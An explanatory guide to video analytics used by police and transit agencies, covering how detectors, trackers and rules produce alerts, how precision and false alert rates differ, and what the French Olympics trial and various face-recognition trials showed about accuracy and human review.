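# Video analytics used by police and transit agencies: how automated conclusions are reached, and how officers should review them

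## What video analytics report, and who acts on the reports

Video analytics software examines camera footage and sends an alert when it finds something its owner has set it to look for, such as a person on the railway track, a face on a police list or a car in a bus lane. Police forces and transit agencies use it because they own far more cameras than their staff can watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them. That count comes from the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial that ran such software on about 800 cameras before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics.

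When the software sends a message, a person reads it, and that person or a colleague takes any action that follows, such as stopping a train, opening a bag, questioning a passenger, making an arrest or issuing a fine. Whether the message justifies the action depends on what the message means, and it is easy to read too much into it.

### From the camera to the officer

In a camera system without analytics, cameras supply the video, servers store it and run the video management system (the program staff use to call up video), and staff watch at workstations. Analytics software runs on a server or inside the camera and examines the same video. The vendor trains the software on many short clips with labels such as "fall" or "no fall". The agency then chooses, for each camera, which events should raise an alert and in which part of the picture (the region of interest). The alert goes to the operator,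 the person in the control room who sees it first.

At SNCF, an alert listed the camera, date, time and type of event. The picture had no marker on the object or person that triggered it. The operator had to find the cause, and could get another angle from any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, including those without analytics. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked a marker on the image. SNCF did not want one, because it preferred its staff to analyse the picture without the software's influence.

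RATP put its operators in a room separate from the security control post. They looked at each alert and, if the risk seemed real or possible, contacted the control post, where staff decided whether to send a team. When there was doubt, two people checked the alert together. Most false alerts therefore never reached the control post. RATP had not planned the arrangement as a safeguard, but used a separate room because, according to the Comité d'évaluation, fitting more screens into the control post was impractical.

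People can stop an error at several points on this path. Whoever sets up the camera can draw the region of interest so that a passenger on the platform does not count as a passenger on the track. The operator can look at the picture and dismiss the alert. Staff at the control post can decline to send anyone. The officer, meaning the police officer or transit official who deals with the member of the public, can see what the camera missed, such as the owner of a bag coming back for it. If the outcome is a fine, someone can still refuse to sign it. Anyone who makes one of these checks before the agency acts is a reviewer. Catching an error early is better for the passenger, who otherwise has to deal with an officer before the error is found.

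French law requires human review. Under the 2023 statute behind the trial, an alert may only draw attention to an event, and cannot by itself be the basis for a decision about an individual or a prosecution. In one SNCF case, the software flagged someone in a tunnel closed to the public. The operator saw the offence on the live video and called the railway's security team. The official report of the offence named the operator as the witness and did not mention the software, on the grounds that a human had made the detection. The report was accurate about who saw the offence, but its readers could not tell that software had prompted the operator to look.

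Some systems send alerts directly to the person who has to act on them. On 30 October 2026, New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) invited companies to test cameras on the front of a subway car that would send alerts straight to the driver's cab. Infobae's *Nueva York probará cámaras con inteligencia artificial para detectar personas u objetos* (2026) reported that the tender papers describe no automatic braking. The driver would therefore be the only reviewer and would have to judge each alert while the train is moving.

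In its earlier notice, *Design-Build Services for Track Intrusion Detection Systems (TIDS) at Two Stations* (2026), the MTA asks for a system that can send stills and video to drivers, station staff and the control center together, and that can verify, escalate, downgrade and clear alerts. The notice does not specify which of these tasks a person must perform.

### Four kinds of output

An *incident alert* reports an event. It means that the picture in the region of interest satisfied a rule at a certain time. The decree behind the French trial allowed alerts for eight kinds of event: an abandoned object, a weapon, movement against the permitted direction, presence in a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a sudden crowd movement, excessive crowd density and a fire. For an unattended bag, the rule might be that nobody has stood near the object for a minute. The owner may be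 standing just outside the frame, so even when the software applies the rule correctly, the alert does not show whether the bag was abandoned or what is in it.

A person-on-track alert likewise doesn't show whether the person fell, jumped or works there. The MTA wants its two-station prototype to go further, distinguishing accidental falls from intentional entry and flagging "erratic movements" on the platform. Both are judgments about a passenger's intentions or state of mind, but the camera records only how the passenger moved.

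An *identity match* links a face or a number plate to a record. A live system compares everyone who passes with a watchlist. A search on a recorded image returns a candidate list, which ranks the stored faces that look most like the one in the image. Suppose that detectives take a still from a shop's camera after a robbery and the search puts a certain man at the top of the list. His stored photograph resembles the face in the still, but he may be a different person, and the person in the still may not be the robber. Evidence of who committed the robbery has to come from a source other than the software, which is what corroboration means. Similarly, a correct read of a plate on a stolen-car list does not establish who is driving, whether the plate belongs on that car, or whether the owner has already got the car back.

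A *proposed violation* goes further, since it amounts to a draft accusation. In Sacramento, cameras on a hundred buses identify and report vehicles that block bus stops and bike lanes. According to the transit agency's general manager, Henry Li (2026), in *How SacRT Harnesses AI Technology Daily*, the programme has led to 35,000 citations and brought the agency $800,000, its 25% share of the citation revenue. To support a citation, such a system has to combine a detection (a stationary car), a location, a plate read and a parking rule, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. Even if all four are correct, the driver may have been exempt, or a police officer may have told them to stop there. Similarly, software for detecting fare evasion can report that someone went through a gate without a recorded payment, but the reason might be a broken card reader.

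In November 2024, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that an authority reviewing a challenge to a parking charge based on geolocation must check whether the photographs confirm the car's stated position. If the photographs cannot settle the question, a properly argued appeal succeeds.

*Search results and written descriptions* are the newest kind of report. An investigator types "man in a red jacket, afternoon, platform 2" and gets back the clips that best match the words. The man in a clip may not be the man the investigator wants, and the search may have missed a better clip. Descriptions come from a vision-language model (a model that takes in images or video and answers in text), which writes a sentence about what happens in a clip. That sentence may include details that are not in the video.

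This kind of search predates these models. The European programme Prevent developed a search for people by clothing colour and general build, without biometrics, and the metros of Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona hosted it. The Comité d’évaluation notes that RATP and SNCF cancelled their own 2024 tests because the 2023 law did not provide for such a search.

A single investigation can use several of these kinds of analytics, and they can be applied to footage from a camera that has none. *Audiovisual Recording Devices, Overt* (2026), the NYPD's policy on its openly carried recorders, states that the devices use no video analytics, but a footnote adds that a still from the footage may be used as the starting image for a face search. The department also deleted an earlier sentence saying that the devices use no artificial intelligence, after public comments pointed out that the industry has no standard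 definition of the term. It is therefore more useful for a reviewer to ask which output reached the officer, and what that output was computed from, than to ask whether a system "uses AI."

### The words for being wrong

Most analytics software attaches a score to each detection or match. The agency or the vendor sets a threshold, and only scores above it raise an alert or return a match. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right unless testing has confirmed that it does. Raising the threshold reduces wrong alerts but makes the software miss more real events.

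For an unattended bag there are four possible outcomes:

| | The software raises an alert | The software raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has left a bag | Correct alert | Missed event |
| No one has left a bag | False alert | Correct silence |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, calculated from the left-hand column. Recall is the share of left bags that raise an alert, calculated from the top row. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, calculated from the bottom row. Operators get a sense of precision within a shift or two, but they can't judge recall from the control room because missed events don't raise alerts.

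Measured precision depends on which alerts count as correct. SNCF counted 270 alerts for unattended objects, of which 168 were false. Of the other 102, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, which was correctly detected but of no interest. Precision was 38 percent if those 81 alerts count as correct and 8 percent if only the remaining 21 do.

Agencies that scan faces tend to publish false alerts as a share of faces scanned, rather than precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, as Biometric Update's *London expands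 LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reported. That false alert rate is slightly lower than the Met's, even though the precision was zero. One alert is far too few to judge a system by, but the example shows that a tiny false alert rate per face scanned doesn't mean a given alert is unlikely to be wrong.

### Who uses which kind

Vendors often advertise incident alerts, but few American transit systems had moved beyond pilots by December 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI on the Rails* (2025), a trade article that draws partly on vendors' claims. Washington's Metro was still merging its camera systems so that it could add analytics for suspicious packages and barrier crossings. The same article says the Las Vegas bus network scans video from more than 400 buses for visible firearms, and trained analysts check each alert before it goes to dispatch. It also reports that the MTA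 uses fare-evasion and tunnel-intrusion detection in its command operations.

The MTA's two track projects are at the procurement stage, and neither was in service in November 2026. The agency aimed to award the two-station contract by the end of the year, according to Route Fifty's *New York MTA seeks AI subway ‘track intrusion’ tech* (2026). It plans to spend another $5 million to $10 million testing the train-front cameras, according to agency documents Khalifeh found for *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people* (2026). In both projects, the equipment will be removed when the test ends.

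France's programme is also still legally an experiment. An amendment to extend it to 31 December 2030 was proposed in the Assemblée nationale in 2026.

Sacramento already issues citations based on proposed violations, but Toronto does not yet. The Toronto Transit Commission is using cameras to measure how often drivers illegally pass streetcars and to test whether the technology is reliable enough for automated enforcement later, according to Metro Magazine's *TTC Launches Camera Pilot to Curb Illegal Passing of Streetcars* (2026).

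Police use of live face recognition is most extensive in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The force has since tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, with staff monitoring remotely and officers waiting nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, and that the West End and Soho are next. These arrest counts show that the system finds people the police are looking for, but not how many of its alerts were wrong.

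### Live pictures and recordings

The time available for review depends on whether the software works on live video or on a recording. In the British Transport Police trial, an officer compares the two images by eye and decides whether to approach. The passenger may pass through the ticket barrier before the officer has finished. A live track alert leaves even less time for review. The force deletes the trial's alert images within 24 hours, so anyone who wants to re-examine the comparison has to do so before then.

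A search of recorded footage can usually wait an hour or a day, which leaves time for a second examiner, a look at other cameras, and a check on where the suspect was at the time of the incident. The limit is how long the agency keeps the video. RATP, for example, ordinarily keeps video from most of its cameras for three days.

Officers who have time to check a match do not always do so. British police request more than 300,000 face searches of recorded images a year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), which covers a national inspection and a Home Office survey. The inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it.

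The UK's data protection regulator reached a similar ranking when it audited the Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reported that the regulator made 11 recommendations on live face recognition and 18 on searches of recorded images, and that all three it marked urgent concerned recorded images. The more serious gaps in oversight were therefore in the use that leaves officers the most time to check. The audit covered governance and data handling and did not test how well anyone compares faces.

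## How software turns pictures into an incident alert

To produce most incident alerts, the software takes frames from the video, finds people and objects in each frame, links them from one frame to the next and applies a rule to the result. The operator sees only the final output, and a mistake at an earlier step can produce an alert that looks just like a correct one.

A simple example is the rule Transport for London (TfL) tried at one station, which was to report anyone who sat on a platform bench for ten minutes. TfL's *Smart Stations* lists this rule under safeguarding.

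### From video to boxes

The cameras in TfL's trial delivered 25 frames a second. Analysing every frame takes a lot of computing, so many systems analyse fewer. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) describes a surveillance system that processes 7.2 frames a second on a laptop. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes one for aerial footage that looks for objects five times a second. At five frames a second, ten minutes on the bench is 3,000 frames.

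Skipping frames makes detection less accurate. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on every second frame of dashcam video and reused its last result for the frames in between. Average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors, fell by 8.6 percentage points. When they skipped four frames out of five, it fell by 28.8 points. The view from a moving car changes much faster than the view of a bench, so the loss on a platform should be smaller, at least for people who sit still.

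Frames or events can also go missing by accident. The system in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) silently drops events when its two-event queue is full. In TfL's trial, a faulty feed sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of 330,000, and the number of frames analysed per second fell to zero. In either case, the operator gets no alert and may assume nothing has happened.

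The software passes each frame it keeps to a detector, a neural network that outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "person, 0.83". Bhise and colleagues first shrink each picture to 640 by 640 pixels, which leaves few pixels for anyone far from the camera. They then discard boxes that score below 0.25. On their test images, the detector found 75 percent of the people, and 85 percent of its "person" boxes were correct. These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy, because neighbouring images in the dataset often show the same scene, and the random split put some in the training set and others in the test set.

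A detector often draws several boxes around one person. To remove the duplicates, the software divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). If the ratio exceeds a limit (0.45 in *TriNetra*), the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other. But the boxes around two different people can overlap just as much, for instance when one stands in front of the other, and the software then deletes the box around one of them. Taherin and colleagues note that some newer detectors output one box per object and don't need this step.

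### Linking the boxes and applying the rule

The detector processes each frame separately, so its output doesn't link a person in one frame to the same person in the next. A second program, the tracker, does this. It uses each box's recent movement to predict where the box should be in the next frame, then pairs the predictions with the new boxes so that the overlap is as large as possible. A series of paired boxes is a track.

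Bhise and colleagues publish all their tracker's settings. The tracker confirms a new track after three matches and deletes a track after 30 frames without a match (six seconds at five frames a second). A box that scores between 0.1 and 0.6 can continue a track but can't start one. This helps the tracker follow people who are partly out of sight, since they tend to get low scores.

Detectors also lose objects for a frame or two for no obvious reason. Taherin and colleagues call this "detector flicker" and output a predicted box when the detector finds nothing. This raised average precision from about 0.57 to 0.62 in their tests. A box that a reviewer sees on the screen may therefore mark only where the software predicted a person would be.

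The software then applies a rule. The 2025 manual for Object Analytics, a program by the camera maker Axis, lists rules for entering an area, crossing a line in a set direction, staying too long in an area and following someone too closely across a line. The program reduces each person to a single point at the feet. If something hides the feet, the program assumes where they are, so a suitcase in front of a passenger can affect whether the passenger counts as inside an area. To measure time in an area, the program starts a timer when a person enters and resets it if the person leaves.

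To flag an unattended bag, software that tracks people and objects must find the bag, work out who brought it, and time how long that person stays away. If the owner's track breaks, the bag has no recorded owner. Other systems ignore ownership and look only for objects that have stopped moving. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) compares two methods of doing this by checking the picture against a stored image of the background, and tests them on illegally parked vehicles. Such a method can find a suitcase that has stood still for a minute, but its output doesn't show whether the owner is standing beside it.

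Some rules also depend on a separate automatic judgment. The system in *Fast Person Detection Using YOLOX With AI Accelerator For Train Station Safety* (2026) looks for people in danger only when there is no train at the platform. It also uses the picture to determine whether a train is there, so if it wrongly detects one, it won't look for people.

### Ten minutes on a bench

Suppose a man sits down on the bench at 14:00. The software analyses five frames a second and uses the tracker settings from *TriNetra*. Within a second, the tracker confirms his track and the timer starts. If nothing interrupts the track, the software raises an alert at 14:10, on the 3,000th frame.

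Suppose that at 14:07 a group of passengers stands in front of him for eight seconds. The detector finds no one on the bench in 40 frames in a row, and after the 30th the tracker deletes his track. When the group moves on, he gets a new track and the timer restarts from zero. The alert is now due shortly after 14:17, but his train comes at 14:16, when he has sat there for 16 minutes without an alert. This is a missed event, even though the detector worked properly whenever he was in view.

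A few interruptions can make the rule unreliable. If gaps of more than six seconds occur at random, on average once every ten minutes, a given ten-minute stretch has about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of having none. In practice, the gaps cluster at busy times, when more people stand in front of the bench.

The software can also make the opposite mistake, treating two people as one, and raise a false alert. A woman has been on the bench for six minutes when a man comes to take her seat. He stands in front of her for a moment, and the software keeps only one box for the two of them. When she walks away and he sits down, it starts a new track for her and assigns her old one to him. Four minutes later, it reports that he has been there for ten minutes because it has included her six.

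The agency can reduce missed events by making the tracker wait longer before it deletes a track. But if the tracker waits 30 seconds and someone sits down 20 seconds after the last person left, it may add the last person's time to the new person's. A longer wait makes this error more likely, so the right setting depends on how busy the platform is.

Published tests provide little evidence of how often either error happens over ten minutes. The longest clip on which Bhise and colleagues tested their tracker had 42 frames. Their loitering rule needs 150 frames, and the bench rule needs a track about 70 times as long as that clip. No clip triggered any of their behaviour rules, and they say that only unit tests (small checks of the program code) support that part of the system.

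The alert may not help the reviewer much here. TfL set up some alerts to include three still images taken one second apart. For the bench rule, these would cover only two seconds of the ten minutes. They could show that someone is on the bench, but not that the same person was there ten minutes earlier.

Some products display more, such as an overlay Axis describes that puts a yellow box and a running timer on anyone who lingers in the area. The timer only shows what the software has counted, so it would also be wrong in the case of the inherited seat. The Axis manual advises against using time rules longer than 30 seconds to start a recording, because it is hard to keep enough earlier video to show what happened before the alert. A reviewer who wants to check a ten-minute claim therefore needs a continuous recording and has to play it from before the person sat down.

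### Thresholds and repeated frames

The score threshold affects false alerts more than almost any other setting. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) tested a person detector on aerial footage with no people in it. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector produced 0.34 false boxes per frame, and at 0.5 it produced 0.012.

Agencies can set different thresholds for different events. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) uses 0.40 for fire, 0.55 for smoke and 0.7 for weapons. The threshold is higher for smoke than for fire because clouds, steam and grey surfaces resemble smoke. After an alert, the software also suppresses repeats of the same event for a set time, so there can be fewer alerts than detections.

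Most systems also require the same finding in several frames before they raise an alert. Suppose a detector labels a black rucksack on the floor as a fallen person in 1 percent of frames. The chance of three such errors in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, but only if the errors were independent.

But the errors aren't independent. A fifth of a second later, the rucksack is in the same place under the same light, so the detector receives nearly the same picture. If one error makes the next 90 percent likely, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 123, so requiring three frames removes only about a fifth of the errors. If the detector misreads the rucksack in every frame, requiring more frames doesn't remove any errors.

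Missed detections also tend to repeat from frame to frame. The detector in *TriNetra* missed about a quarter of the people in its test images. If its misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss the same person 30 times in a row less than once in a billion billion times, and the software would almost never lose track of the man on the bench. It loses him because whatever hides him in one frame usually hides him in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that, in tracking cars, the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

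False detections also cluster by scene. In *Moving Like a Human*, most came from one video with swaying vegetation. At the lower threshold, that video had 0.65 false detections per frame, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 in the two calmer videos. Better detectors may not solve this. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) found that false detections caused by background clutter stayed high even as detectors improved in other respects.

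Checking repeated frames helps against errors that appear only briefly. Dumitru and Spînu tested their fire and smoke detector on 25 harmless clips. The raw detector gave a false alert on 13 of them. The full system, which requires a finding to persist, gave one false alert. It still caught 23 of 24 real fires and smoke plumes.

This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the full system because the raw detector failed a clip if it made a single error in any frame. The full system also filtered by size and colour, so the test doesn't show how much the repeated frames contributed. With one failure in 25 clips, the true failure rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Combining frames also could not correct plates that the system's plate reader misread in almost every frame.

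An error can look more trustworthy when it persists across frames. *PTC-IoU* (2026) proposes a measure of detection quality that rises when high-confidence boxes reappear in the next frame. A rucksack that the detector steadily mistakes for a person would score well. A second camera is a better check than a second frame because the angle, the background and often the light are different.

### Methods without an explicit rule

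Drawing a box around each person works badly in dense crowds, where people hide most of each other's bodies. The Axis program can raise an alert when, for example, its count for an area stays above 50 people for a minute. But its manual recommends choosing an area where people don't often overlap, which excludes the crowds an agency would most like to measure. The manual also warns that stationary objects resembling people can add to the count.

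Tracking can make such counts steadier, and *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) compares counting with and without it. For very dense crowds, developers usually train a network to estimate density directly. The network assigns each small patch of the picture a fraction of a person, and the sum of the patches is the estimated count. To convert the count into people per square metre, someone must have measured the floor area the camera covers. A reviewer can count heads in the still image and compare the total with the estimate, but can't see which people the network missed.

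*Action classifiers* work on short clips, because a single frame may not be enough to distinguish a hug from a fight. Dumitru and Spînu's classifier takes two seconds of video and divides a total score of 1 among three labels: normal, fight and vandalism. It raises an alert if fight or vandalism scores above 0.5. It has no label for play or for "don't know", so the score for a clip of teenagers play-fighting is still divided among those three.

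The classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of 441 validation clips and confused vandalism with the other two labels less than 1 percent of the time. But the vandalism clips came from a YouTube search and the others from an existing surveillance dataset, so the network may partly have learned to distinguish the two collections. If so, it would do worse on a station's own cameras. The label also applies to the whole clip, so it doesn't identify who was fighting.

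*Anomaly detectors* learn what is usual in a place and report departures from it, instead of looking for events on a fixed list. The system in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* divides the scene into a grid and records for each cell how often things pass through, how fast they move and how long they stay. Its score for staying too long is (d − m) / 2.5m, where d is how long the object has stayed and m is the running average for that cell. If the average is two minutes, a stay of seven minutes scores 1. The system gives no scores until it has observed the scene for long enough.

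This method doesn't require anyone to define an offence, but its results depend on what other people do in the same place. If passengers often sleep on a certain bench, the average stay there rises and a long stay stops being unusual. A wheelchair user who waits where few others do may get a high score for an ordinary wait. The average also keeps changing, so a reviewer who checks an alert a week later can't reproduce the score unless the system saved the average it used.

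| Method | What a reviewer can inspect afterwards | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, tracks and a rule | The box and label, the score, the region of interest, the rule and the time counted | Why the detector chose the label; whether the track stayed on one person, unless the agency kept the video |
| Crowd density estimate | The picture, the estimated count and the limit that triggered the alert | Which people the network counted |
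| Action classifier | The clip, the label and the score | Which person or movement produced the score |
| Anomaly detector | The track and its score | What the system treated as usual at that moment, unless it saved this |

Even the middle column applies only if the product saves these details and lets the agency see them. Outside documentation may not fill the gaps. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence with Vision-Based Systems for Monitoring Trespassing* (Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues, 2023), written for the US Federal Transit Administration, reviewed standards and surveyed transit agencies. It found few documents that explain how such systems behave, and the nine agencies that replied were not using any standards for them. Only one of the nine was then installing such a system, so the survey is better evidence of the lack of guidance than of how agencies use these systems.

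### When the alert names an intention

Software can measure posture, movement or duration. Agencies often want to know about something the software can't measure, such as aggression or the risk of suicide, so they choose a visible sign, called a proxy, to stand in for it.

TfL wanted its trial to detect acts of aggression but could not get the training data it needed. It switched to detecting raised arms, which are common in aggressive behaviour, and still listed the results as "Arms raised, acts of aggression". People also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat. One advantage of the change was that staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise their arms to call for help.

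The bench rule is also a proxy, because the software measures only how long someone has sat there. TfL based some of its safeguarding time limits on past behaviour linked to suicide attempts, so a long stay may be a good reason for a member of staff to go and speak to the person. Doing so does little harm if the person is only waiting for a friend.

*TriNetra* has an "erratic path" rule that divides the distance between a person's start and end points by the length of the path they walked, and raises a flag if the result is below 0.4 after at least 50 observations. If a passenger walks 30 metres along the platform to read the departure board and then 20 metres back, the result is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2, so the path counts as "erratic". Whoever reviews the MTA's planned alerts for erratic movements will need to know what the winning system calculates.

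The shop system in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) has a "suspicion" filter that flags a person who stays for three seconds and does one more thing, such as moving a hand towards their body. A customer who stops at a shelf and puts a phone in a pocket can meet both conditions. The filter only selects clips for a vision-language model to examine. If a similar filter sent its alerts straight to a guard, it would flag a large share of ordinary customers as suspicious.

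A proxy can therefore fail even when the detector, the tracker and the rule all work. To find out how many of the people who sit on a bench for ten minutes are at risk, the agency would have to record what staff learned from speaking to them, because testing the software on more video will not show this.

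## How often an alert is right, and how an agency measures it

How much an operator can trust an alert depends on both the software and how often the event happens. If hardly anyone who passes a camera is on the watchlist, even very good software can produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and the police want 10 of them. If the software has a recall of 90 percent, it finds 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 0.01 percent, it also flags about 10 of the other 99,990 people, so slightly fewer than half of its alerts are right.

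The formula is:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prevalence (the share of people who are on the watchlist), r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of passers-by who trigger a true alert, and the bottom is the share who trigger any alert. In the example this comes to 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0001), or about 47 percent.

| People on the watchlist, out of 100,000 | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
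|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the software's false positive rate tenfold lowers precision to 8 percent, and so does moving the same software to a place with a tenth as many wanted people.

An agency therefore can't use the precision from a vendor's test to predict the precision it will get on its own cameras. Suppose half the clips in the test show a weapon, and the software has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. In the test, 99 percent of alerts are correct, but on a station camera where one clip in 10,000 shows a weapon, fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be correct. Recall and the false positive rate change less between the test and the station if the footage is similar, so an agency should ask for those two figures and put them into the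 formula with its own prevalence.

### One trial, two error rates

From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned faces from a marked van at 43 locations. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists final totals of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force prints "0.00065%" beside the 9, which is the number of incorrect alerts as a percentage of all faces scanned.

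That percentage is the 9 incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned, or about one false alert for every 153,000 faces, which is useful to a passer-by. Officers deal only with people the software has flagged, so they need the share of alerts that were wrong. That was 9 of 292, or 3.1 percent, which is about one alert in 32.

A precision of 97 percent is a good result. The false positive rate in the trial was about 150 times lower than the 0.1 percent that the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia used in a warning reported by IT Brief Australia. The group correctly said that a rate of 0.1 percent would give 100 false alarms for every 100,000 people.

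A correct alert here means only that the person was on the list. The force made 122 arrests. It also counted 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, half the number of alerts. The totals don't count people on the list who walked past without an alert, so they can't be used to calculate recall. The force says it uses a conservative threshold to keep incorrect alerts down, but this also makes misses more likely.

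The base rate also varied within the trial. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or about 7 per 100,000, compared with about 24 per 100,000 everywhere else. Perhaps fewer people on the list go to the fair. If the false positive rate was the same there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 alerts would have been false, or around a tenth instead of 3 percent.

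Early results can mislead because they cover few alerts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported an early count of 33 alerts, 2 of them incorrect. That is 6 percent, but the true share of incorrect alerts could have been anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

A system that gives no false alerts in a trial may still give many in regular use. British immigration officials tried live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 and scanned about 7,500 faces with no incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. When there are no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), which here is 0.04 percent. That is below the trial's target of 0.1 percent, but at that rate the station example would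 have 40 false alerts for every 9 true ones.

### Moving the threshold

The table below shows how missed events increase as the threshold rises. It uses invented figures for ten days at the same station, with a million passers-by, 100 of them on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
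| High | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% |

Raising the setting from low to medium removes 900 false alerts, but the system misses 7 more people. A further increase to high removes only 90 more false alerts, and the system misses another 20 people.

The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the system misses a person on the track, that person may die, while a false alert may take half a minute of an operator's time, so the agency should accept many false alerts. A false face match can lead police to stop the wrong person, which is a reason to set the threshold higher for face matching.

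Agencies tend to set high thresholds because operators see every false alert but almost none of the missed events. During the Olympics, RATP set the speed that would trigger a crowd-movement alert so high that it received none. Cannes raised its threshold after a bad first trial, and its managers and staff called the drop in false alerts decisive, but they could not tell how many real events the new setting missed.

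### The French trial

Both examples come from the French trial of 2024, whose evaluation includes counts of correct and false alerts by type of event. The four participants were the Paris police prefecture, SNCF, RATP and Cannes. By the end of the year they had used the software at 33 events and about 70 places, at a cost of roughly €0.9 million. SNCF and RATP each analysed up to 300 video feeds at once, the police up to about 190, and Cannes 17.

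The Interior Ministry chose the software after testing five competing products on sets of images made for the purpose. Performance in these tests counted for only about 22 percent of the overall mark, while price counted for 40 percent. Three companies won contracts, but only two products went into use. The police, SNCF and RATP all used Wintics, and Cannes used Videtics. The results are therefore mainly about one product, and none of the users could compare two products on the same cameras.

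During a set-up period before each event, staff drew the regions of interest, chose the limits and ran the software without acting on its alerts. A ministry official had to supervise this period, which restricted how long it could last. RATP had ten days before the Olympics, and Cannes had four before its film festival. In 23 days of set-up, SNCF logged 662 alerts, of which 437 were false, so precision was 34 percent. Precision rose to 58 percent once the software was in use. Better settings may not explain the whole gain, because the mix of event types may also have changed.

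The software did not learn from the footage while in use. According to the Comité d’évaluation, results improved over the year because staff became better at setting up the software and working with the vendor.

### Results by event type

Most of the counts below come from the Comité d'évaluation. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the Senate's law committee, adds SNCF's results for density and crowd movement. An alert is "correct" if the software detected what it was set to detect.

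| User and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, whole trial | Presence in a forbidden zone | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| | Unattended object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| | Excessive density | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 1 | too few |
| RATP, Olympics | Presence in a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| | Unattended object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| | Excessive density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
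| | Crowd movement | 0 | – | – |
| Police, Paralympics | Excessive density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| | Fire | 7 | 4 | too few |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | too few |

SNCF and RATP used the same product in different stations and got similar results. About three quarters of their forbidden-zone alerts were correct, compared with a third or fewer of their unattended-object alerts. This is probably the most useful finding for another railway, because it suggests that the type of event affects accuracy more than the station does.

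The figures in some of the other rows are less reliable than they look. SNCF's perfect score for density is based on 28 alerts, and users often set a high limit for triggering one, such as more than five people per square metre. The police fire detector was right four times out of seven, yet the Comité d'évaluation judged fire detection very unsatisfactory because both products confused fires with ordinary lights. The police list has no row for forbidden zones, although committee members saw alerts of this type, many of them false, at the rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne. The prefecture kept no statistics during the Olympics.

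The police never put into operation the function for detecting people on the ground after a fall. During set-up, the software mistook any object of about the right size for a person, and the prefecture dropped the function.

Some published percentages conflict with the counts, so it is safer to check the raw numbers before quoting the trial. The committee says more than 80 percent of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Given the other counts for that period, this would require at least 684 correct forbidden-zone alerts, but SNCF recorded only 660 in the whole trial. The Senate report gives 23 percent for SNCF's unattended-object alerts, but the counts work out to 33 percent.

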